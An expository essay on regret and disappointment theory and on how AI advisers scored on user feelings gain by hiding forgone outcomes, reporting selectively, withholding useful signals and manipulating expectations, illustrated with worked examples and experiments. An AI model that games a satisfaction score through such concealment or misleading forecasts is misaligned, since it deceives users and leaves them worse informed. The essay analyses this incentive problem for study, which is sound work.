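# How regret-sensitive AI objectives reward controlling what people learn and expect

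## Regret, disappointment and why an AI might be scored on them

Regret is the unpleasant feeling of believing that another available choice would have turned out better. Disappointment is the unpleasant feeling that a result is worse than expected. Economists and psychologists study both, mostly to explain how people choose when outcomes are uncertain. Both matter for AI because they lower user satisfaction, which developers often use to train and judge AI systems. A regret-sensitive objective gives an AI system a lower score when users feel regret or disappointment, or when a model predicts that they will. But a system can raise this score without improving anyone's results.

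Suppose a woman asks an assistant to help her choose between two health insurance plans. The first costs $2,400 a year and covers her medical bills after she pays the first $5,000. The second costs $4,800 a year and covers them after she pays the first $500. She chooses the first plan, then breaks her hip and has $20,000 in medical bills. She pays $7,400 in total that year, and would have paid $5,300 with the second plan.

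The assistant can influence how she feels about her $7,400 bill without changing the amount. It can limit what she later learns. If a year-end statement leaves out what she would have paid under the other plan, she may never discover the $2,100 difference. It can also shape what she expects. If it had told her in January to budget $9,000 for a bad year, $7,400 would have come as a mild relief. Finally, it can change what she compares the bill with. The cheaper plan looks like a bargain next to the $20,000 she would have owed without insurance.

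Some of this is harmless, or even good advice. If she had underestimated the cost of a bad year, a warning would have been true and useful. But a score based only on how she feels rises whether the warning is true or false.

### Telling regret from disappointment

Regret and disappointment both come from comparing what happened with what might have happened. A person who feels regret imagines having chosen differently in the same circumstances, so she still breaks her hip but has the other plan. If she feels disappointment, she imagines that she chose the same plan but never fell. *On bad decisions and disconfirmed expectancies* (Zeelenberg, van Dijk and colleagues, 2000), a review of the psychology of the two emotions, illustrates the difference with two gambles whose payoffs depend on which of five equally likely states of the world occurs.

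| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble X | $250 | $100 | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Gamble Y | $0 | $250 | $100 | $100 | $50 |

Someone who picks X and lands in state 2 gets $100 and learns that Y would have paid $250. That person has cause for regret but not disappointment, since X pays $100 on average (the review gives $125, which is an arithmetic error). Someone who picks Y and lands in state 5 gets $50, which is less than Y pays in most other states. This person is disappointed but has nothing to regret, because X would also have paid $50. The pleasant counterpart of regret is rejoicing, and that of disappointment is elation. Someone who picks X and lands in state 1 feels both, because X pays more there than Y does and more than X pays on average.

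People control their choices but not the state of the world, so regret should go with a sense of responsibility. Zeelenberg and colleagues describe experiments in which a decision-maker reached a poor result either by choosing or through a random procedure. Participants attributed more regret to the person who chose and more disappointment to the person whose result was random. Connolly, Ordóñez and Coughlan had challenged the link between regret and responsibility in 1997 with their own experiments, and *Reconsidering the Relation between Regret and Responsibility* (Zeelenberg, van Dijk and Manstead, 1998) responded to them. If the link holds, an assistant that makes a choice for its users, instead of helping them choose, might turn some of their regret into disappointment. This is a guess, because the experiments used a random procedure rather than an adviser, and people can regret having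 trusted an adviser.

Regret and disappointment also feel different. In another study in the review, participants recalled an episode of intense regret or intense disappointment and rated what they had felt and wanted on a nine-point scale. The urge to kick oneself averaged 7.11 for regret and 5.16 for disappointment, and the urge to correct the mistake averaged 6.80 and 4.89. Powerlessness was higher for disappointment, at 7.08 compared with 5.84 for regret. The feelings still overlap a good deal. People remembering a disappointment reported a moderate urge to kick themselves, and thoughts of a lost opportunity were about equally strong in both groups.

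Studies that ask people to recall a regretful or disappointing event may partly measure how people use those words, because the experimenter supplies them. *Emotional Reactions to the Outcomes of Decisions* (Zeelenberg, van Dijk and colleagues, 1998) partly avoids this problem by following a recall study with two that used stories instead. In the recall study, 130 students described a regretful or a disappointing event and then listed ways it could have gone differently. The regret group mostly changed their own actions, and the disappointment group mostly changed the situation. In the second study, all 50 participants read the same story about a person to whom something bad happens. Those told to undo the event by changing the person's actions reported more regret than disappointment, and those told to change the situation reported the reverse. A third study, with 140 participants and a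 different story, gave the same result. So what a person focuses on can determine which of the two feelings the same bad event produces, at least when the event happens to someone in a story.

### Three meanings of "regret"

Regret has two other technical senses, and neither is a feeling. Full-information regret is the gap in value between the option a person took and the best one available, whether or not the person ever learns of it. For the woman with the broken hip, it is $2,100. Leaving the other plan out of her statement may spare her from feeling regret, but it doesn't reduce this amount. She could also feel regret when her full-information regret is zero. In a year without illness, the cheaper plan she chose is the better one, but a friend who gets the arithmetic wrong could still persuade her that she chose badly.

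Decision theorists have long used the full-information sense of regret. Under the minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage introduced in 1951, a decision-maker finds the largest gap each option could produce and picks the option whose largest gap is smallest. The cheaper plan can fall behind by at most $2,100, in a year of heavy bills, and the more expensive plan by at most $2,400, in a year with no bills. The rule therefore selects the cheaper plan, without taking anyone's emotions into account.

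In machine learning, cumulative regret measures how much a learning algorithm loses over many rounds compared with the best fixed policy. For example, if a system recommends plans to 10,000 customers in turn and improves as it goes, its cumulative regret is the difference between what those customers got in total and what they would have got if the system had followed the single best rule from the start. A proof that an algorithm has low cumulative regret shows that this difference is small, but doesn't show how any customer feels.

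### Why count feelings as part of the result

An objective can value only the features of a result that are listed in its outcome description. For an insurance plan, the list might include only money and medical care. The case for adding feelings to the list came from a puzzle in economics.

The standard account of rational choice under uncertainty is expected utility theory. It gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, weights that number by the outcome's probability, and recommends the option with the highest total. The theory rests on consistency conditions called axioms. One of them, independence, requires that a consequence shared by two options should not affect the choice between them. In the 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais devised two pairs of gambles on which many people violate this condition. The outcome of each gamble depends on one ticket drawn from a hundred.

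| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people choose A, the certain $1 million, over B. Many of the same people choose D over C, since a 10% chance of $5 million looks better than an 11% chance of $1 million. But within each pair, the last column is the same for both options, and without that column the two pairs are identical. Preferring A to B requires that 0.11 × u($1 million) be greater than 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u($0), where u is utility. Preferring D to C requires the opposite, so no set of utilities for money is consistent with both preferences.

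One explanation for people's inconsistent choices under uncertainty is that consistency is too mentally demanding. David Bell proposed another in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982), suggesting that money alone may not fully describe an outcome. A person who learns that another option would have been better suffers a loss that the payoff leaves out, and someone willing to give up some money to avoid that loss will show some of the known paradoxes of choice. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden independently developed a similar theory and published it the same year. Regret theory, as economists now call it, assumes that people foresee the regret or rejoicing each option could bring and take it into account when they choose.

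In Allais's gambles, someone who picks B and wins nothing knows that A would have paid a million, because A always pays. Someone who wins nothing with D has much less reason to think that C would have paid, since C usually pays nothing either. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than just winning nothing, and once the outcomes are described in a way that includes this difference, taking A and then D no longer involves valuing one outcome in two ways. This explanation works only if C and D have separate draws. If one ticket decides both, as a literal reading of the table suggests, the holder of ticket 1 who picked D knows that C would have paid a million, and the regret is the same as under B.

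Disappointment theory doesn't need that condition, because it compares a result with what the person expected from the option she chose. Bell (1985), in *Disappointment in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, gives the example of winning $10,000 in a lottery, which may please someone much more if it is the top prize than if it is the lowest. He suggests that people may be paying a premium to avoid disappointment. Loomes and Sugden (1986), in *Disappointment and Dynamic Consistency in Choice under Uncertainty*, also assume that people form expectations about uncertain prospects. A result below the expectation subtracts from the basic utility of what they receive, and a result above it adds to that utility. In Allais's case, a person holding B has a 99% chance of at least a million, so winning nothing would be a severe shock. It would be less of a shock to a person holding D, who was more likely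 than not to win nothing.

The theories make different predictions about gambles X and Y. Both gambles offer the same five payoffs with the same probabilities, and only the pairing of payoffs with states differs. Expected utility theory therefore predicts indifference, and so does a theory with disappointment alone. But the gambles differ in the regret they can cause. Choosing Y risks one large regret, from getting $0 when X would have paid $250, while choosing X risks two smaller ones, of $150 and $100. A person who minds large regrets more than in proportion to their size will prefer X.

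A theorist who could add any feeling to the description of an outcome could make every choice look consistent, and the theory would predict nothing. Regret theory and disappointment theory avoid this by fixing in advance what each feeling depends on. Regret theory still permits circular preferences, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and most accounts of rationality forbid these. Bell nevertheless thought that including regret might make expected utility theory a more convincing guide to what people should do, as well as a better predictor of what they will do. A designer who agreed with him would have a respectable reason to put regret into an AI adviser's objective, though whether feelings should count there is a separate ethical question.

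### From feelings to scores

No instrument measures regret directly. Pleasure was central to early theories of decision making, and Mellers (2000), in *Choice and the Relative Pleasure of Consequences*, attributes its later loss of influence largely to worries about measurement. Regret theory faced the same worries early on, when the economist Paul Anand doubted that researchers could easily measure what people would sacrifice to avoid regret and suspected that they might confuse regret with disappointment. Bell (1985) responded to these objections in *Reply—Putting a Premium on Regret*.

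An AI developer therefore has to train on something observable that stands in for the feeling, such as ratings, returned goods, complaints, or another model's predictions of these. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce what human raters prefer, developers usually fit a second model to the raters' judgements and use it to score the many answers that no human reads. Zeelenberg and colleagues cite two sets of experiments, one by Inman, Dyer and Jia and one by Taylor, in which the experimenters varied the results of the options participants chose and the options they turned down. How highly participants valued what they got depended on how it compared with both their expectations and the option they had turned down. If ordinary satisfaction ratings behave in the same way, a system that learns from them has a regret-sensitive objective, whether or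 not its developer intended it.

The choice of stand-in affects which feeling the score measures. A study of dissatisfied customers by Zeelenberg and Pieters, also in the review, found that disappointed customers complained to the service provider and told other people about the bad experience. Regretful customers switched providers, and those with more regret tended to talk about the experience less, perhaps because it reflected badly on them. A company that trained its assistant to minimise complaints would mostly be responding to disappointment, and would hear little from customers who decided they had chosen wrongly and left.

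A rating also depends on when the user gives it. An immediate rating, given at the end of an interaction, comes before the user knows the consequences. The woman choosing insurance would rate the conversation in January, when her hip was still sound. A hindsight rating comes after she has seen some of the consequences, or a simulation of them. Even a few weeks' delay may not be enough, because regrets change over time. Gilovich and Medvec, whose work the review summarises, found that people's regrets over things they did hurt more in the short run, while regrets over things they left undone hurt more in the long run. A survey sent soon after a decision would therefore give too much weight to regrets about acting, and a system that learned from it might tend to advise people to leave things as they are.

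Regret can also be useful to the person who feels it, and a score that only penalises regret ignores this. Zeelenberg and Beattie asked participants to propose how to divide a sum of money with another player, who could accept the offer or reject it and leave both with nothing. The other player was a computer program that accepted the offer. Participants then learned how much less they could have offered. Those who could have kept another 10 guilders felt more regret than those who could have kept another 2, and they offered less in a second round against a new opponent. The difference in offers disappeared when the researchers adjusted statistically for regret, which suggests that the stronger regret led participants to offer less. Hiding the size of the overpayment would have spared participants that regret, but it would also have kept them from learning that they had offered too much.

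## The formal argument and its conditions

A person who never learns how the forgone option turned out has nothing definite to regret. Cerrone, Feri and Neary (2023), in *Ignorance is bliss*, build a model on this observation. Someone chooses between a safe option, whose result is always known, and a risky one that may turn out well or badly. If she takes the safe option, she later learns how the risky one turned out with probability φ. Regret counts against her with weight κ, which is zero for a person who doesn't mind it. When the risky option turns out well, the score of the safe option is

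value of the safe option − φ × κ × (value of the risky option's good result − value of the safe option).

When the risky option turns out badly, the safe option scores its own value, because the model leaves out rejoicing. The risky option scores its full value if it turns out well. If it turns out badly, it loses κ times the amount by which it falls short of the safe option. That loss doesn't depend on φ, because she always knows what the safe option would have given her.

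The idea is older than this model. Bell (1983), in *Risk Premiums for Decision Regret*, discussed cases in which people never find out what the options they turned down would have produced. According to Krähmer and Stone (2005), in *Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, Bell expected a sure thing to become more attractive when people wouldn't learn the gamble's result, and he thought experimenters should concentrate on that prediction. Cerrone and colleagues describe a less obvious case that Steven Humphrey added in 2004. When the same payoff can arise in several states of the world, a person who receives it doesn't know which state occurred, so she can't tell what the alternative would have produced. Humphrey extended the original regret theories to allow for this.

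In the model of Cerrone and colleagues, φ depends on what other people choose. The argument here assumes instead that an AI adviser sets φ by deciding what to report afterwards, and that the adviser's score is the user's score. Their paper doesn't take this step, but it requires no new mathematics. φ appears only in the penalty on the safe option, where it multiplies two quantities that can't be negative. The safe option therefore scores highest when φ is zero, for any user who minds regret and any risky option that might have done better.

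### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from a published paper. Plan A is worth 50 for certain. Plan B is equally likely to be worth 120 or 0, so it averages 60. The regret weight is 0.5.

| | B turns out at 120 | B turns out at 0 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| User takes A, adviser reveals B's result | 50 − 0.5 × 70 = 15 | 50 | 32.5 |
| User takes A, adviser hides B's result | 50 | 50 | 50 |
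| User takes B | 120 | 0 − 0.5 × 50 = −25 | 47.5 |

An adviser that always reveals B's result does best by recommending B. An adviser that can hide it does best by recommending A and then saying nothing about B, which leaves the user 10 worse off on average. Recommending A remains the better choice for this adviser as long as the chance that the user finds out B's result is below one in seven.

Regret by itself doesn't distort the advice in this example. When the adviser always reveals B's result, B leads by 15, which is the difference of 10 in average value multiplied by 1.5. Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Lin (2026) prove a general version in *Regret in Games*. If regret grows in proportion to the gap in payoffs, and a person learns the same things whatever she chooses, then the option with the highest average payoff is still the best one for her. The best result she could have had in hindsight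 doesn't depend on her choice, so it cancels out of the comparison, leaving the average payoff multiplied by one plus the regret weight. The distortion appears only when her choice or the adviser affects what she learns.

It also depends on the adviser being unable to hide what A would have paid. A user who takes B and gets nothing knows she would have got 50 from A. If the adviser could hide that as well, B would score 60 and the adviser would recommend it. An adviser that can hide results therefore favours options whose alternatives are easy to hide. These are often safe options, because people already know what a safe option would have paid, but they aren't necessarily worse than the alternatives.

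The user may not be worse off with A, despite the loss of 10. If regret is as bad for her as the model assumes, being left in ignorance with A, at 50, is better for her than B, at 47.5. Cerrone and colleagues similarly conclude that when feedback determines which option the members of a group choose, they would all prefer beforehand that everyone take the safe option and nobody find out. An objection to the adviser therefore has to appeal to something the score leaves out. For example, the user might want to know the truth even if it hurts, or need it for her next choice. If she understood the trade and accepted it, she would have much less to complain about.

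An adviser with many users may be able to keep a result hidden without withholding any report. In the model, nobody learns the risky option's result if nobody takes it, and a person who doesn't take it is more likely to learn the result the more others do. Suppose B turns out the same way for everyone. With the numbers above, each user does best by taking A if all the others take A, and B if all the others take B. Everyone taking A scores 50 per user, while everyone taking B scores 47.5. An adviser scored on the total would therefore recommend A to everyone, and nobody would learn B's result. Cerrone and colleagues, who also tested their theory in an online experiment, think this may help explain why farmers are slow to adopt new crops. If they all keep the old crop, none of them finds out whether the new one would have succeeded.

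### Regretting an option whose result stays unknown

The model assumes that a person can't regret passing up an option if she never learns how it would have turned out. Cerrone and colleagues concede that this conflicts with ordinary speech, since people often say they regret passing up options whose results they can never know. Battigalli and colleagues make the weaker assumption that a person who doesn't know the result of the forgone option compares what she got with what she believes the option was worth on average.

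This change corrects the advice in the example. A user who took A and heard nothing more believes that B was worth 60. She regrets the difference of 10, at a weight of 0.5, so A scores 45. B still scores 47.5, so the adviser recommends B again. But the change doesn't correct the advice in every case. If B's good result were 110 instead of 120, B would score 42.5 and hidden A 47.5, so the adviser would still recommend A, the plan with the lower average. Under the first assumption, being able to hide B's result changes the recommendation whenever B's good result is between 100 and 125. Under the second, the range is 100 to about 117.

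Hiding B's result also still raises the score of any user who has already taken A, from 32.5 to 45. If she learns the result, her regret is 70 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 35. If she knows only the average result, her regret is 10. This gap follows from Jensen's inequality, which states that if a function bends upward, its average over several values is at least as large as its value at their average. Regret bends upward at the point where B's result equals A's, because it is zero below that point and grows with B's result above it. Since regret can't fall below zero, learning that B failed can't make up for learning that it succeeded.

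The gain from hiding B's result is the regret weight times what knowing that result before choosing would have been worth to the user. This follows from the theory of Battigalli and colleagues, although they don't put it this way. Had she known the result, she would have taken B when it paid 120 and A when it didn't, for an average of 85. Without it, the best she could do was 60. The information would therefore have been worth 25 to her, and the gain from hiding it is 25 times the regret weight, or 12.5. So an adviser gains most by hiding the facts that would have been most useful for the decision, and gains nothing by hiding facts that couldn't have changed it. For example, if B were certain to beat A and the only question was whether it paid 60 or 100, her regret at having chosen A would average 30 whether or not she learned which.

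#### When rejoicing counts too

So far, the user has gained no pleasure from bad news about B. If she can also rejoice at having avoided B, revealing B's result becomes more attractive. The table covers a user who took A and who, if she hears nothing about B's result, compares A with B's average value. It keeps the regret weight at 0.5 and varies the weight on rejoicing.

| Weight on rejoicing | Adviser reveals B's result | Adviser hides B's result |
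|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.5 | 45 |
| 0.2 | 37.5 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 45 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 45 |

Hiding gains nothing when the two weights are equal, because the painful and pleasant surprises cancel out. This holds only if both feelings grow in proportion to the gap and the user makes some comparison even when she hears nothing. If she makes none, hidden A scores 50 and hiding still gains 5, because B is the better plan on average and news about it is, on balance, unwelcome.

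The incentive to hide therefore depends on regret hurting more than an equal amount of rejoicing pleases. Krähmer and Stone assume this, citing three experimental papers in support. They also assume that the pain grows faster than the size of the shortfall, and prove that a person with such feelings always prefers to learn less about the options she turned down. But they say they chose this shape for regret because it is an elegant way to produce the avoidance of feedback that experimenters had already found, so the proof can't count as separate evidence for that avoidance.

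Other work suggests a different shape for regret. Krähmer and Stone note that Mellers and colleagues thought the pain of regret levels off as the shortfall grows. If so, someone already sure she chose the worse option might do better to learn the exact result, since one small regret and one very large one would hurt less on average than two medium ones. Laciana and Weber (2008) fit a single model of regret and disappointment to Allais's puzzle in *Correcting expected utility for comparisons between alternative outcomes*. They find that the regret part must curve upward (a positive second derivative) and the disappointment part downward (a negative one). If the regret part depends only on the difference between the two results, an upward curve would make revealing the result score better than hiding it. Theory alone doesn't settle whether the incentive is to reveal or to hide, and the answer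 may differ from person to person.

#### Selective reports and withheld advice

An adviser that sees B's result before deciding what to report can also tell the user when B failed and stay silent when B succeeded. With a rejoicing weight of 0.2, a user who infers nothing from the silence scores 60 when B fails and 45 when it succeeds. Her average is 52.5, compared with 45 if the adviser never reports. But a user who understands the strategy knows that silence means B paid 120, so her average is 37.5, the same as if the adviser had told her everything. Selective reporting therefore works only on users who don't understand it, while never reporting works on everyone because the silence carries no information.

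The same incentive can affect what the adviser says before the choice. In an example from Battigalli and colleagues, a person can take a bet that wins or loses 1. A free signal would tell her whether her chance of winning is 60% or 30%, which are equally likely. Without the signal, she declines the bet and gets 0. With it, she bets only when the chance is 60%, and gains 0.1 on average. But she sometimes loses and regrets betting. If her regret weight is 0.75, the signal lowers her average score from 0 to −0.05, so she refuses to look at it. An adviser scored on her feelings would have the same reason to withhold the signal from her, although Battigalli and colleagues consider only her own decision.

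Battigalli and colleagues do discuss one case in which somebody else controls the information. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays what she bid, a winner who sees the losing bids may regret having offered too much. If the auctioneer keeps those bids secret, the winner has less to regret. They show that if a bidder's beliefs about her rivals are held fixed, secrecy makes her best bid the same or higher, which benefits the seller. They suggest that planners more generally could get more of what they want by adjusting what regret-prone people learn afterwards.

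### Lowering expectations

An objective that counts disappointment can also reward controlling what the user expects. Suppose a plan delivers 50 and, in line with the disappointment theory of Loomes and Sugden, each point below the user's expectation costs 0.5 and each point above it adds 0.2. (This example and the ones that build on it are new illustrations of the theory.) The plan scores 40 for a user who expected 70, 50 for one who expected 50, and 54 for one who expected 30. An adviser that can set the expectation freely scores highest by setting it as low as possible, and the plan would score 60 for a user who expected nothing.

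If a user starts with an accurate idea of the possible results and updates correctly on honest information, her expectation may go up or down, but on average it stays where it began. This is the law of iterated expectations, and it limits how freely an AI can set her expectations. If a forecast sometimes lowers her expectation, then at other times the forecast, or its absence, must raise it.

Honest information can still raise the score by preventing surprises. Suppose the plan delivers 70 or 30 with equal probability, and the user knows this.

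| What the adviser says beforehand | Plan delivers 70 | Plan delivers 30 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so the user expects 50 | 74 | 20 | 47 |
| The true result | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| "30" every time, and the user believes it | 78 | 30 | 54 |
| "30" every time, and the user ignores it | 74 | 20 | 47 |

The accurate forecast raises the score by 3, even though the user's expectation still averages 50. No honest policy can do better with a user who updates correctly. Her surpluses and shortfalls are equal on average, and the shortfalls count for more, so surprises can only lower her score. To get above 50 by lowering her expectations, the adviser has to mislead her. Hiding the forgone option, however, raises the score even with a user who reasons perfectly and knows exactly what the adviser is doing.

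The table leaves out the disappointment that bad news can cause. In *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans* (2009), Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin developed a model in which people feel gains and losses whenever their beliefs about the future change. Suppose the user feels the news as strongly as she would have felt the result. An accurate forecast then lowers her score by 10 when it is bad and raises it by 4 when it is good, which cancels the gain of 3 and leaves her average at 47. The false forecast of 30 lowers her score by 10 every time, so her average drops from 54 to 44, below what it would be if the adviser had said nothing. The model also allows distant news to affect her less than the result would, in which case some of the gain from an early forecast remains.

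That removes the incentive to mislead only if the adviser's score includes the moment when the news arrives, which a survey sent after the result may miss. The user may also have had no expectation before she asked, in which case a low first forecast doesn't lower her expectations.

A more practical limit on lowering expectations is that a user who expects too little from an option may turn it down for another. If the plan delivers 50 and another one delivers 40 for certain, a user who expects 30 from the first will take the second, which gives a score of 40. The adviser does better to let her expect 41 from the first, which gives a score of 51.8. The adviser can get around this limit in two ways. If it is the user's only source on every option, it can lower her expectations of them all by the same amount, which leaves their order unchanged. Or it can wait until she has signed the contract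 and can no longer decline, and lower her expectations then.

### How the time of the rating changes the incentive

The argument for lowering expectations assumes that the user rates the plan in hindsight. Suppose instead that she rates it immediately, at the value she expects from it.

| User's expectation | Immediate rating | Rating after the plan delivers 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
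| 30 | 30 | 54 |

An adviser scored on immediate ratings gains by promising too much, and one scored on later ratings gains by promising too little. Combining the two ratings can make an accurate promise score highest. With these numbers, that happens when the immediate rating makes up between a sixth and a third of the score. The adviser does better by understating if the share is smaller, and by exaggerating if it is larger. But the range depends on how strongly a user feels shortfalls and surpluses, so a share that rewards honesty with one user could reward misleading another.

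Some results arrive too late for any rating. Battigalli and colleagues consider a voter who is deciding whether to support a carbon tax and may die before the worst effects of doing nothing appear. However much she cares about those effects, she can't regret them after her death, so in their model regret doesn't influence her decision. Surveys have the same limitation on a shorter timescale, since an adviser has nothing to gain or lose from regret that its users feel after the last survey.

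Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, show that immediate ratings can reward misleading advice even when the AI can't lie. In their model, the AI's payoff depends on the conversation and the facts, not on how things turn out for the user, so the AI is rewarded for seeming helpful at the time. Theorists of RLHF have proved related results about raters who see only part of what a system does.

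In their example, a user chooses between two products. Product A is always worth 0 to her. Product B has two features, each equally likely to be good or bad. B is worth 2 to her if both are good and −1 otherwise, so without advice she expects −0.25 from it and buys A. The AI knows both features but can mention only one, because messages have to be short. An infinite penalty rules out false statements. The AI's payoff is the improvement that the fact it mentions would appear to bring if the user took it at face value.

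Mentioning a bad feature of B brings no apparent improvement, because the user was going to buy A anyway. Mentioning a good feature raises B's expected value to 0.5, since the other feature is as likely to be good as bad. The AI therefore mentions a good feature whenever there is one. This happens in three of the four equally likely cases, and both features are good in only one of those three. A user who understands how the AI chooses what to mention expects (2 − 1 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0 from B, the same as from A, so the advice is worth nothing to her even though it is true.

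Immorlica and colleagues don't work out the case of a user who takes the advice at face value, but she does no better. She buys B in three cases out of four, expecting 0.5 each time, and averages 0. In two of those three cases, she would have been better off not buying. The AI could help her more while still mentioning only one feature. If it mentioned a bad feature whenever there was one, a user who knew the policy would infer from hearing about a good feature that both were good. She would buy B only when it was worth 2, and the advice would be worth 0.5 to her on average.

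Immorlica and colleagues suggest that judging satisfaction only in hindsight might avoid the problem, and in this game it would. A user who buys B discovers its bad feature for herself, so she would give a poor rating to an adviser that had steered her towards it. But a user who buys A cannot learn about B this way, and her hindsight rating could still depend on what the adviser later tells her.

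## Experiments on learning about the option not chosen

An adviser gains by hiding how a forgone option turned out only if learning it makes people feel worse on balance. Some researchers have tested this directly by showing people how the option they rejected turned out and asking how they feel. Others tell people in advance which outcomes they will learn and observe what they choose, assuming that people who expect a result to hurt will try to avoid seeing it. In all these experiments, the experimenter decides what people can learn, and no adviser is being scored.

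### How feedback changes feelings

In 1999 Barbara Mellers, Alan Schwartz and Ilana Ritov designed a gambling task that later researchers have reused. People choose between two lotteries and then rate how they feel about the result. In some rounds they see only their own lottery's result (partial feedback), and in others they see both (complete feedback). *Different Attentional Patterns for Regret and Disappointment* (Bault, Wydoodt and Coricelli, 2016) summarises the findings. With partial feedback, winning $8 felt better when the same lottery could have lost $32 than when it could have won $32. With complete feedback, the other lottery's result also changed the ratings. Camille and colleagues repeated the task in 2004 and found that regret under complete feedback had a stronger effect than disappointment under partial feedback.

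Bault and colleagues tested whether regret adds to disappointment or replaces it. They tracked the eye movements of 20 adults in Lyon over 80 choices, half with partial and half with complete feedback. When both results were visible, participants compared their own result with the other lottery's, especially after a loss, and ignored what their own lottery might have paid instead. If people generally do this, a person who can't see the forgone result may go back to comparing her result with what she had hoped for, so the adviser would gain less from hiding it than the regret it prevents. Camille and colleagues had found that both comparisons affected people's ratings under complete feedback, and a study of 20 people is too small to settle the disagreement.

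An experiment with blackjack also suggests that one feeling can replace the other. Marcatto, Cosulich and Ferrante (2015), in *Once bitten, twice shy*, had 105 students play a round on a computer for a €5 prize. They rigged the game so that every player reached 18 and the dealer reached 19. The 90 who stopped at 18, the sensible choice, then saw the card they would have drawn next. For half it was a 2, which would have won the game, and for the other half it was an 8, which would have lost it anyway. The students rated their feelings from 1 to 7.

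| | Next card would have won | Next card would have lost |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | 3.21 | 1.31 |
| Disappointment | 3.68 | 5.23 |
| Overall negative feeling | 3.16 | 3.09 |

An adviser scored on reported regret would do much better with users who saw the 8. An adviser scored on overall mood would do about equally well with both groups. With only 45 students in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a difference of half a point in mood. Everyone saw a card, so the experiment can't show how students would have felt if the card had stayed face down.

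Satisfaction with a product can also change after someone has used it. In *Wow, I Could've Had a V8!* (Inman and Zeelenberg, 1998), business students chose between two brands of pen or mechanical pencil, tried their choice and kept it. They then read reviews of both brands, presented as coming from *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products. The researchers decided at random which brand the reviews favoured. The table gives the averages for 74 students on 12-point scales.

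| | Reviews favour the other brand | Reviews rate them alike | Reviews favour the chosen brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 7.0 | 8.2 | 9.6 |
| Would choose it again | 4.9 | 8.7 | 10.8 |

The pens were the same regardless of the reviews, so a report that arrives after the choice can change satisfaction without changing the product. But the experiment doesn't isolate regret. Students whose reviews favoured the other brand also read that their own pen was poor and tended to dry out, which could have lowered their satisfaction even if they had never thought about the alternative. The reviews affected the wish to choose the same brand again more than they affected satisfaction, and Inman and Zeelenberg found that satisfaction explained only part of that change. A company that tracked only satisfaction would therefore underestimate how many customers were ready to leave.

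### Choosing what one will find out

A sure thing usually protects people from both regret and risk, so choosing it doesn't show which of the two they wanted to avoid. In *Consequences of Regret Aversion*, Zeelenberg, Beattie and colleagues (1996) separated the two motives in three experiments. They offered people a safer and a riskier gamble, matched to be equally attractive. Everyone expected to learn the result of the gamble they chose. The researchers also told some people that they would learn the safer gamble's result whatever they chose, and told others the same about the riskier one.

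| Result revealed whatever the choice | Someone who picks the safer gamble learns | Someone who picks the riskier gamble learns |
|---|---|---|
| Safer gamble's | Only her own result | Both results |
| Riskier gamble's | Both results | Only her own result |

A person who cares only about risk should choose the same gamble whichever result she is sure to learn, while one who wants to avoid regret should choose the gamble that spares her from comparing results. Inman and Zeelenberg report that most people chose the safer gamble when they were sure to learn its result, and most chose the riskier gamble when they were sure to learn the riskier one's result. So the wish to avoid regret can make people take more risk as well as less. This agrees with the feedback model, in which the safe option loses its advantage once people are certain to learn the risky option's result.

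In *Consequences of Regret Aversion 2*, Zeelenberg and Beattie (1997) looked for the same effect in more realistic decisions. In one experiment, people chose between a safer and a riskier investment. Some of them read that their sister had put money into the riskier one, so they would hear how it did. These people preferred the riskier investment, while those who read nothing about a sister preferred the safer one. As Inman and Zeelenberg point out, this design is flawed because a sister's decision to invest is also a recommendation.

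Two further experiments used the money-dividing game described earlier, called the ultimatum game. A generous offer is the safe choice because the other player will probably accept it. It also normally protects the proposer from regret, since she never learns how little she could have offered. Zeelenberg and Beattie removed this protection by telling some proposers that they would find out the lowest offer the other player would have accepted. These proposers offered less, risking rejection more. Marcatto and colleagues also cite experiments by Larrick and Boles (1995), who studied negotiation, and by Ritov (1996) as evidence that people avoid feedback on options they didn't choose. Ritov's work suggests that people respond to the size of the possible regret as well as its likelihood.

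Inman and Zeelenberg had 67 business students read about consumer choices, such as buying a computer. In that example, a local shop with a solid reputation sold a decent machine, while a distant mail-order company with poor customer service sold a faster one for the same price. Some students read that a newspaper would soon review the local shop's computers, some read that it would review the mail-order company's, and the rest read nothing about a review. The students had to choose before any review appeared, so it couldn't inform their decision. The table shows the share who chose the riskier option.

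| | Feedback expected on the safer option | No feedback mentioned | Feedback expected on the riskier option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment | 9.5% | 18.5% | 38.9% |
| Computer | 13.6% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| Long-distance phone company | 9.1% | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| All three | 10.6% | 21.0% | 37.0% |

The pattern is the same in every row, but it rests on few decisions. The percentages in the bottom row correspond to about 7, 17 and 20 risky choices, and each student made three of the choices counted. A separate analysis, which allowed for these repeated answers, found that feedback also affected how likely students said they were to pick the riskier option. Inman and Zeelenberg conclude that the effect is stronger for decisions that are costly to reverse, but in their own test the effect of feedback didn't differ significantly between the scenarios. News of a review may also have made a little-known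 company seem more respectable, which would produce some of the same pattern without any regret.

#### The Dutch Postcode Lottery

Outside the laboratory, the Postcode Lottery in the Netherlands gives people feedback on the option they didn't choose. The number is the player's postcode, so people who didn't play can find out that they would have won. In *Consequences of regret aversion in real life*, Zeelenberg and Pieters (2004) compared it with the National State Lottery, which sells ordinary numbered tickets, so people who don't buy one have no number to check. From four studies of people who weren't students, they report that the earlier findings on anticipated regret, which came largely from students making hypothetical choices, extend to real decisions about whether to play.

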